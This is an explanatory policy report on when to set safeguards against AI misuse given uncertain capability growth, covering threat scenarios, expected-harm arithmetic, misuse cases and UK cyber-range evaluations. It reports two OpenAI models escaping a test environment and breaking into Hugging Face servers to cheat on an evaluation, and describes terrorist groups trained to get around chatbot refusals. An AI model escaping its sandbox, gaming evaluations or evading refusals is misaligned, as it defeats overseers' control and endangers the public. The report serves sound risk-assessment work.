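# Setting safeguards against AI misuse when the speed of progress is uncertain

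## The decision and why the speed of progress matters

General-purpose AI systems learn patterns from very large collections of text, images and other data, and can then do many different jobs, such as summarising a contract, translating a letter or writing a program. People who mean harm can use the same abilities to write malicious software or to learn a laboratory procedure for making a poison. AI companies and governments therefore have to decide which protections to require and when to have them ready. The timing is hard to decide because protections take months or years to build, and nobody knows how capable the systems will be by then.

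### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, sets no minimum size or training budget for the frontier in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), so last year's frontier model can be ordinary today. In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Zvi listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among the new models of November 2026. People who pay for a leading chatbot are probably using a frontier model, or something close to one, even for everyday tasks such as checking a tenancy agreement.

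*Misuse* means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a swindler has a chatbot write an email in the name of the victim's bank. An assistant that deletes family photographs when its owner only asked it to tidy a folder also causes harm, but nobody intended it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, calls the first "malicious use" and groups the second under "malfunctions". In the best-known malfunction of 2026, two OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models, as OpenAI confirmed in July. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), nobody had ordered the break-in, which the models used to cheat on an evaluation. A criminal could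 deliberately use the same skill, but misuse and malfunctions require different protections, because checking users' identities does not prevent harm when no user had bad intentions.

*Uplift* is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of success, or the harm done, beyond what they could achieve with the tools they would otherwise have. Suppose the swindler's clumsy emails get two replies per thousand, and a chatbot's polished ones get eight. If free translation software would have gotten him six, the chatbot's uplift is two replies per thousand.

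A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the chance or the harm of misuse, whether inside or outside the model. Examples include a chatbot refusing to write a scam email and a bank clerk calling the customer before releasing a large payment.

The *release condition* is how a developer makes a model available, whether for internal use, to vetted users, to the public through a service, or with open weights. Similarly, some medicines are given only in hospitals, some need a prescription, and some are sold in supermarkets.

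A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, then run and alter it. A hobbyist can run one offline on a home computer and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and no company will see what he asks of it. The developer cannot take the model back after releasing it, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. On that evidence, restricting access to a frontier model delays the spread of its cyber skills by a matter of months.

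### Three fields of misuse

Cyber operations are frequent and comparatively easy to measure. Attacks leave traces on the victim's machines, and researchers can count the vulnerabilities a model finds in real software. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI. Even a flaw that nobody has yet exploited can be disruptive. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

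Chemical and biological attacks, by contrast, are rare, but a single one could be catastrophic. Because there are few attacks to count, the evidence comes mostly from tests and laboratory studies. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It remains hard to tell how much the need for materials still holds novices back.

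Crimes such as fraud, blackmail and sexual deepfakes are very numerous, and most are small compared with a weapons attack, though they can hurt the victim badly. The FBI put US losses from internet scams and other online crime at almost $21 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before. Infobae reports that the Stanford panel behind the AI100 study attributes a good part of the increase to AI. That attribution is a judgement, since the total covers online crime with and without AI, and Bengio and colleagues found no systematic data on how often criminals use AI or how much harm results. Victims also often keep quiet out of embarrassment.

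These differences affect when safeguards are needed. The World Internet Conference recommends prompt response and containment for harms that occur often and spread fast. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before deployment and setting thresholds in advance. A bank can learn from this month's frauds and tighten its checks next month, but with an engineered pathogen, the first case to learn from might already be a disaster.

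### Two ways to be wrong

Acting late allows harm that earlier safeguards could have prevented, and some safeguards no longer work if they come too late. For example, a government gains little by deciding that a model is too dangerous for open release if thousands of people downloaded the weights months ago.

Acting early also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens also blocks people who develop vaccines against them. Limits on cyber capabilities can slow work on tools that find vulnerabilities before attackers do. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, highlights this problem from the international report. Ordinary users face refusals, identity checks and higher prices.

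An early measure may also aim at the wrong threat or fail to work. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, warning labels on AI-generated videos raised viewers' accuracy in spotting deepfakes from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people still missed them. Labels do not address the harm from sexual images of children, which does not depend on anyone believing the images are real. A legislature that relied mainly on labels would have burdened every honest film-maker and left most of the problem unsolved.

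Bengio and colleagues call the choice between these errors the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures if they act early, but they may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. The reviewers face the same problem. Their February 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025. They also published an interim update in October 2025 because a single yearly report could not keep up, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

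Acting too late is harder to reverse than acting too early, because nobody can recall a downloaded model, whereas a legislature can repeal a needless rule, even if slowly. The argument for acting before the evidence is complete is therefore strongest where harm would be large and irreversible, and much weaker for everyday fraud.

### The range of progress to 2030

How long a government can safely wait depends on what AI systems will be able to do, and Bengio and colleagues give a very wide range for that. They judge that between 2026 and 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, for instance because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, turned this range into four scenarios for the review.

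| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What would lead there | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Fast at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable and in need of close supervision | Existing methods reach their limits, or investment drops | Passenger aircraft speed, level since about 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants with some memory and error correction, poor at learning new skills | Smaller returns from larger models; shortages of hardware, data and energy | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
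| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that finish many month-long digital tasks under general direction | Larger training runs, better reasoning methods, new algorithms | Computing power on chips, doubling about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | As good as or better than people at cognitive tasks, and able to set and revise their own plans | Algorithmic breakthroughs, with AI doing more of the work of AI development | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

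The review treats all four as plausible, so a policymaker has to plan for anything between an unreliable assistant and a substitute for a skilled employee. In a pilot survey, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that as much progress as occurred from 2018 to 2024 could happen in two years, and generalist forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Events since the review, such as the PHP flaws, have looked little like a stall, though one could still begin later in the decade. At the other end of opinion, Zvi wrote in November 2026 that superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not.

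### What a year of preparation is worth

A safeguard that takes a year to build can be comfortably early or already late, depending only on the growth rate. A small calculation shows this. One common measure of capability is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate. For software work at 80% success, Bengio and colleagues put it at about 30 minutes, with a doubling roughly every seven months over six years; measurements published in 2026 point to faster growth. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that a certain safeguard must be ready when models can do four-hour tasks. Going from 30 minutes to four hours takes three doublings, so the time available is three times the doubling time. (In general, if capability doubles every *d* months and the danger point lies *m* times above the present level, the time left is *d* × log₂ *m* months.)

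| Doubling time | Time until four-hour tasks | A 12-month safeguard begun today | Task length at which work must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 36 months | 24 months early | 2 hours |
| 7 months | 21 months | 9 months early | about 73 minutes |
| 4 months | 12 months | just in time | 30 minutes |
| 3 months | 9 months | 3 months late | 15 minutes |

The same decision, made on the same day, would be two years early in the top row and three months late in the bottom row. In the top row, users would bear the burden of the safeguards for two years before they did any good, and the threat might change in the meantime. The last column matters most to an official waiting for a signal to start. If capability doubles every three months, work should have begun when models could manage only 15-minute tasks, and in this example they have already passed that point.

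Real timetables are about this long. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that in December 2026 Burnham, the British prime minister, committed to pushing for major safeguards before the G20 summit he is to host in November 2027. His commitment followed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute. Over twelve months, a capability grows a little more than threefold if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

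The calculation simplifies reality. If a test understates a model's true ability by half, the planner unknowingly has one doubling time less to prepare. Some abilities also improve suddenly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step.

Planners can also err in the other direction, because AI capabilities shown in tests take time to have effects in the world. AI systems that match doctors at diagnosis in research settings often take another three to five years to reach ordinary clinics. Criminals may well move faster than hospitals because they don't need regulatory approval, but they still have to find the tools and learn to use them. Experts disagree about how long such delays will last. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend contingency plans for several scenarios, since planners can fail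 either by underestimating new capabilities or by overreacting to advances that never become practical.

### Who decides

Developers decide first, because they choose the release condition. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. These practices are mostly voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make them law. A committee of British MPs heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, as the Society for Computers & Law reports in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

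The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's science and technology department since its founding in November 2023, tests the most powerful models before release. It can advise and warn, but as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it cannot compel a company to hand over a model and depends on the laboratories' goodwill. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million.

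Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Part of the Commerce Department, it evaluates advanced models and, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, has a role in the administration's framework for testing them before deployment. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by La Nación, describes a centre that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring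 the centre more influence and money.

Legislators and ministers decide what is binding. The British committee wants ministers to determine how much risk society should accept, the AI Security Institute to supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the result. It found ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any definition of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds. Without that definition, the institute would have no standard to measure against and the regulator would have none to enforce. Evidence is also scarce elsewhere. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

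### The tasks in order

Whoever decides has roughly the same work to do, and most steps need the result of the one before.

1. Describe the threats, and the harm that occurs without AI, since uplift is a difference and needs a baseline.
2. Test what the models can do.
3. Correct the test results for known errors.
4. Forecast how fast the capabilities will grow.
5. Set the thresholds that trigger safeguards.
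6. Choose safeguards for the model and for access to it.
7. Prepare defences in the rest of society before a capability spreads.
8. Compare the candidate policies at several speeds of progress.
9. Write rules that officials can revise when the forecast turns out wrong.

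## Describing the threats and the harm that occurs without AI

A threat description helps a planner only if it names an actor, a target and a method. "AI could enable cyberattacks" is too vague to test. If the description is instead "three people with ordinary programming skills lock a regional hospital's patient records and demand payment", the planner can see whose abilities to measure, which defences to check, and roughly how much harm a successful attack would do.

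### Writing a scenario

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares scenarios that some AI companies have put into their safety frameworks. In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI system breaks into a company network that has every software update installed and good security practices in force. It finds the sensitive data and moves from machine to machine until it can hold the company to ransom or steal its secrets, for much less than the same service costs on the black market. The black-market price serves as a baseline, since criminals can already hire hackers.

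Meta's scenario does not specify the attacker. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, imagines a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work, and $1 million to spend on computing. The attacker's skills and resources matter because the same model could greatly help a student but add very little for an intelligence service with hundreds of specialists.

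The analyst then breaks the attack into stages. The stages of a ransom attack might be getting a foothold, gaining wider access, locking the data and collecting the money. Those of a biological attack are usually called planning, acquisition, production and release. At each stage, the analyst asks what the actor could do without AI and what AI changes.

No list of scenarios is complete. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, attribute this partly to the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. A coastal town makes this mistake if it builds its sea wall only as high as the worst flood on record. Carpenter and colleagues recommend systematically inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios and combining them with quantitative work. The quantitative work is essential because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is.

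### Expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put numbers on a scenario with a short formula:

Expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from one success. The harm AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all scenarios. AI can increase any of the three terms by making attempts easier and therefore more numerous, making each one more likely to succeed, or making a success more damaging.

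"Expected" harm means harm averaged over many years. An attack that would kill 100,000 people and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year has an expected harm of 1,000 deaths a year, although in any single year it would kill either no one or 100,000 people.

When an attack has several stages that must all succeed, P is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose a gang makes 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from companies, and each success does $1 million of harm. The gang must trick an employee into giving up a password, use the employee's account to reach the company's backups, and then make the company pay. All the numbers in this example are invented.

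| | Gets a password | Reaches the backups | Company pays | Successes a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05 | $50,000 |
| AI writes the emails | 40% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.2 | $200,000 |
| AI also gets through the network | 40% | 10% | 50% | 20 | $20 million |

In the second row, the gang is four times as good at stealing passwords but still succeeds only once in five years, because hardly anyone with a password reaches the backups. In the third row, AI also helps the gang reach the backups, and expected harm is 100 times higher than in the second. A test that measured only the emails would give the same result for both rows.

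A fourfold improvement at any one stage multiplies the total harm by four, but the other stages determine whether that adds $150,000 or $15 million. AI can add only a limited amount of harm at a stage that is already easy. Because half the companies pay anyway, even a perfectly persuasive ransom note could only double the harm.

Alternative routes have the opposite effect from required stages. Anterola and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can get in either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. The chance of getting in is then

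1 − (1 − chance by trickery) × (1 − chance by software flaw)

With chances of 10% and 5%, the gang gets in 14.5% of the time. If AI raises the second chance to 40%, the total rises to 46%. Training the staff to recognise fake emails would then help little, because even if no employee ever fell for one, the gang would still get in 40% of the time. (The formula assumes that the two routes succeed or fail independently. In practice, a company that neglects staff training may well neglect software updates too.)

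When attackers differ in skill, multiplying the average success rates for each stage can underestimate how many succeed overall. Suppose half of them pass each of two stages 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. The average at each stage is 50%, which suggests that 25% pass both. The true figure is 41%, because the skilled half usually passes both stages. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not adjust the stages to the type of attacker and ignores correlation between stages, which is another reason to specify the type of attacker first.

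For terrorism, there are often no figures for the attempt rate, success rate and severity that could be multiplied to estimate expected harm. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) instead rates each in words such as "realistic possibility". It concludes that more frequent wars outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and its most confident judgment is about the effect on the success rate. Such ratings reflect how little is known, but a government cannot use them to determine whether one risk is twice as large as another or a thousand times as large.

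### Baselines

For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of about $500 billion of harm a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti produced this estimate in early 2026 after reviewing 27 earlier ones. They extrapolated from a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world, and used global spending on cybersecurity as a third indication of the harm.

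The FBI's figures are far smaller. The bureau received 859,532 complaints in 2024 with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint, and the losses rose to almost $21 billion in 2025. Anterola and colleagues treat the 2024 total as a lower bound. Unreported crime explains only part of why the global estimate is 30 times as large. The FBI receives complaints mainly from Americans, and the global estimate also includes the cost of responding to attacks and defending against them.

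The $500 billion figure is a weak foundation. Its interval is so wide that if AI increased cybercrime by a tenth, the added harm could be anything from $10 billion to $100 billion, and nobody could detect the change. The estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. It includes defence spending, so a company that buys security software because it is worried about AI increases the measured harm even if no attack occurs. Anterola and colleagues also use the figure as the baseline without AI, although criminals were already using AI by then. The baseline therefore probably includes some of AI's contribution, which would make the calculated uplift too small.

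Guns, homemade explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to a study by Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian for the Washington think tank CSIS, summarised in Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026). Chemical and biological attacks have been few. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin nerve gas on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Both attacks long predate chatbots, so the baseline for chemical and biological attacks without AI is low but above zero.

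Some specialists expect AI to change this pattern only gradually. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable technology, and that many predicted uses of AI remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Experimenting with new methods also exposes a group to surveillance and infiltration, which makes proven ones more attractive.

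Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* also describes past fears as exaggerated. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration went to war in Iraq because it feared terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, but actual terrorists managed only crude weapons of low lethality. The article nevertheless predicts that AI and synthetic biology will let well-educated terrorists create pathogens that earlier militants could not. One of its reasons is that the warnings now come from AI industry leaders instead of politicians. This is weak evidence, because those leaders benefit when people believe their products are powerful. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that scientists have not yet reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology.

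### Cyberattacks with AI

In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month. The attacker gave the agent some preferences and a cover story. The agent then scanned thousands of the gateways employees use to log in remotely, broke into networks, collected passwords, wrote malware, copied sensitive data and drafted ransom notes demanding up to $500,000.

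Jackson and colleagues rely on an account from Anthropic, whose product the attacker used. Anthropic explains that AI supplied expertise the attacker lacked. If so, the uplift was large. The company has an unusually good view of such cases, but it also has an interest in how people see them. The ransom notes show what the attacker demanded, which may be much more than anyone paid.

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. By its account, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work on its own, including finding vulnerabilities and copying data from government agencies and technology companies. This percentage measures how much labour the AI replaced, which is different from uplift. A state that employs hackers could have done much of the same work without AI, only more slowly and against fewer targets. In the formula,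 AI probably raised N more than P.

Anthropic's next misuse report, published in September 2026, covered December 2025 to August 2026. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, the company found misuse by spyware vendors, state-sponsored propagandists and "politically motivated individuals", and said that even people working alone could now create threats that were impossible a year before. The company also described nine influence operations. Some of the groups behind them created hundreds of social media accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people.

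Misuse can be hard to recognise. In one case, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more dangerous. The company said that such work could also lead to better vaccines and treatments. Nobody can tell from the request alone whether it came from a would-be attacker or a virologist.

Nearly all the cases in the report involved older models. Anthropic says those models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

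### Terrorist groups

The most detailed evidence on terrorism comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her findings, which she published in July 2026. Both main factions set up special units to put fighters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and other systems. Foreign jihadists trained commanders in person, including one session for some 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters, and showed them how to get around refusals. When a company blocked an account, the units switched to another.

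Former members said AI had helped the group make stronger explosives and improve its tactics. One said the group had once sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made sense. ADF Magazine reports that when the Nigerian army dug trenches around its bases, the group's commanders asked AI how to jump them on motorcycles.

All of this is testimony from people who believed in the tools. Juelich does not claim to have measured how much AI added or to have found attacks that would have been impossible without it. A group that loses 60 men in one raid might have decided on its own to send fewer. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that AI mostly improves capabilities such groups already have and is less likely to produce new types of attack.

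The testimony is also somewhat old. ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, although HSToday mentions training sessions up to 2025. Either way, the accounts mostly concern models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence of willingness and organisation than of what a group could do with a current model.

Juelich mentions two further cases in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used Anthropic's coding tool to write guidance software for a rocket. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported that four leading chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The chatbot case was a test, and a viable plan counts as uplift only if it is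 better than what the plotter could have found without AI. Juelich writes that no known case has yet amounted to a mass-casualty attack.

### Fraud and sexual images of children

Jackson and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that criminals use AI across the whole fraud supply chain, and that North Korean operatives who can barely program use it to hold engineering jobs at large American companies. Meta's framework includes a scenario in which AI runs a long investment or romance scam from the first message to the movement of the money. Here the likely effect is again on N, because a swindler who has to befriend each victim over several weeks can manage only a limited number at once, and an automated system removes that limit.

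Official loss figures cannot confirm this, because a person who loses her savings to an online romance scam knows how much she sent, but usually doesn't know whether a chatbot wrote the messages.

The attack chain for producing sexual images of children is much shorter, because making the image already does harm. Once a model will make such images, there is hardly any later stage at which to stop the offender. Police can count the images they find, but they will find those made with an open-weight model on a home computer only if the offender shares them or the police seize the computer.

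### What the counts miss

Company reports leave out most misuse. A company can see only what happens on its own service, catches only part of that, and publishes only a selection. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse", so the number of cases doesn't show how common misuse is. No company has a record of how open-weight models are misused. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards, said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that anyone can find some 15,000 models on Hugging Face that users have retrained not to refuse harmful requests.

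Police statistics are also incomplete, because many victims never file a complaint and investigators may be unable to tell whether the offender used AI. Like company reports, they therefore undercount how often misuse occurs. Company reports may still overstate how much AI contributed to a case, by presenting a crime as a breakthrough when older tools would have worked nearly as well.

Rare events raise a different problem, since there may be none to count. There has been no catastrophic AI-enabled attack in the four years since the first popular chatbots appeared in late 2022, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an attack were 5% a year, the probability of four years without one would be 0.95⁴, or 81%. Even at 20% a year, it would be 41%. The record is evidence against the claim that such attacks are easy and that many people are attempting them, but it can't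 distinguish a risk of 5% a year from one of 0.1%. For an attack that might kill 100,000 people, this is the difference between 5,000 expected deaths a year and 100. For most of those four years, the models were also weaker than the ones now in use.

### Predictions that can be checked

In a pre-mortem, planners imagine that a disaster has already happened and ask what led to it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Such predictions are one way to keep scenarios rigorous, because later events can prove them wrong.

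Such predictions need a clear definition of the event. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the group counts a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California's and New York's AI laws use the same numbers to define catastrophic risk.

Casper expects the first such event to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. He would be wrong if the attackers relied on a closed model with strong safeguards. His statement that "something's eventually going to happen" can never be proven wrong because it has no deadline. His claim that there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now" is only slightly easier to check, since a risk can be credible even if nothing happens.

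Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, gave a firmer timeline in the Financial Times article that The Irish Times republished. He anticipated a leap in AI's biological abilities within a year, and "potentially" either another disruption on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in or a bioweapon incident affecting a whole society. The last two outcomes differ so much in severity that a forecast covering both does little to help someone decide how much to spend on vaccines.

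Casper said that open-weight models stay about six months behind closed ones, so an open-weight model with the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol might appear by around Christmas 2026. This is his most testable remark, because testers can give the open model the same tasks as the closed ones without waiting for an attack.

The prediction about the attack itself will be harder to settle. If the attackers use a closed model, the company may have logs of what they asked. If they download an open-weight model and run it themselves, there may be no record unless investigators recover their computers, so one of the two cases that Casper considers most likely will probably leave the least evidence.

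## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help with, work that would cause serious harm if misused. One example is helping the three people with ordinary programming skills who want to lock a regional hospital's patient records. A tester could ask the model a few hundred questions about computer security, give it one faulty program to break into, or connect it to a copy of a hospital network and see how far it gets. She could also recruit volunteers with similar skills, give half of them the model, and count how many in each half succeed. Each of these tests costs more than the one before it and more closely resembles the actual crime.

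### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest way to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has used them since its early days, describes prompting a model with hundreds of questions and scoring the answers with software. A low score can save testers more expensive work, because a model that knows hardly any virology can't help much with a virus. A high score shows only that the model has the knowledge. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement by Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), models already outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. Now that high scores are normal, question sets do little to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

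Single technical tasks require the model to do something, and in cybersecurity they are mostly "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a small system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as breaking into websites and working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

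In 2023 models solved fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. In a later comparison, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes that gap as within the margin of error.

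These tasks have become too easy for the best models, so the results no longer show which of those models is stronger. Only six tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

Scores on single tasks are also weak evidence of whether a model can complete many tasks in a row. In a 32-step attack, a model with a 90% chance of passing each step would finish about 3% of the time. With a 95% chance it would finish 19% of the time, and with 98%, 52% of the time. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the model gets one try at each, though in practice it can often go back and find another way. An official who saw single-task scores rise from 95% to 98% might not realise that the model had gone from usually failing at the whole attack to succeeding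 about half the time. Testers therefore also run long simulated operations, in which the model has to carry out the attack from beginning to end.

All these tests measure what the model can do, but only a controlled trial with people measures uplift directly. The organisers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one group the AI system and the other the tools they would have without it, and compare how many succeed. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use AI might already be keener or better educated. Trials take months to run and analyse, so stronger models are usually available by the time the results appear. The volunteers must also do a harmless task that resembles the dangerous work, and the organisers have to judge whether it is similar enough.

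### How a cyber range works

The long cybersecurity operations take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a complete attack. In AISI's first ranges, experts set up the computers and services and planted a chain of vulnerabilities, so that exploiting each one lets the model reach the next. The model starts with some access to the network. It enters a command, reads the result and chooses the next one, until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

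The Last Ones, a cyber range that imitates a company's network, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Counting completed steps makes it possible to compare models even when none can finish. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April 2026 and was the first model to finish.

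| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
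| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two versions of Mythos Preview are checkpoints, copies of the same model saved at different times during its development. Success on The Last Ones doubled between them, but the name stayed the same. A regulator who approves "Mythos Preview" based on one test may therefore be approving a more capable version than the one tested.

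AISI tested the first version of Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated site with industrial control equipment. The model failed, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to cross first, so the test did not show whether it could attack industrial machinery.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. They have planted weaknesses, nobody defends them, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network. The results don't show whether it could do the same to a well-defended one.

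### Zero Energy

To find out, AISI built Zero Energy, a company network without a planted route. Security specialists had reviewed its design, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review it.

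The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Like many real companies, it uses Active Directory, Microsoft software that keeps a list of users and computers and controls who may log in where. It has separate directories for its offices, administrators and researchers, so an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators have a special workstation for sensitive work, the computers sign or encrypt the messages they exchange, and protection software automatically looks for malicious programs.

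The model starts on an attacker's computer connected to this network, but it has no login. Its goal is to get a scrambled copy of the password for the main administrator account in the research directory. An intruder with that copy can control the directory's Windows computers. AISI told the models only the goal. They formed guesses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to check those guesses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges.

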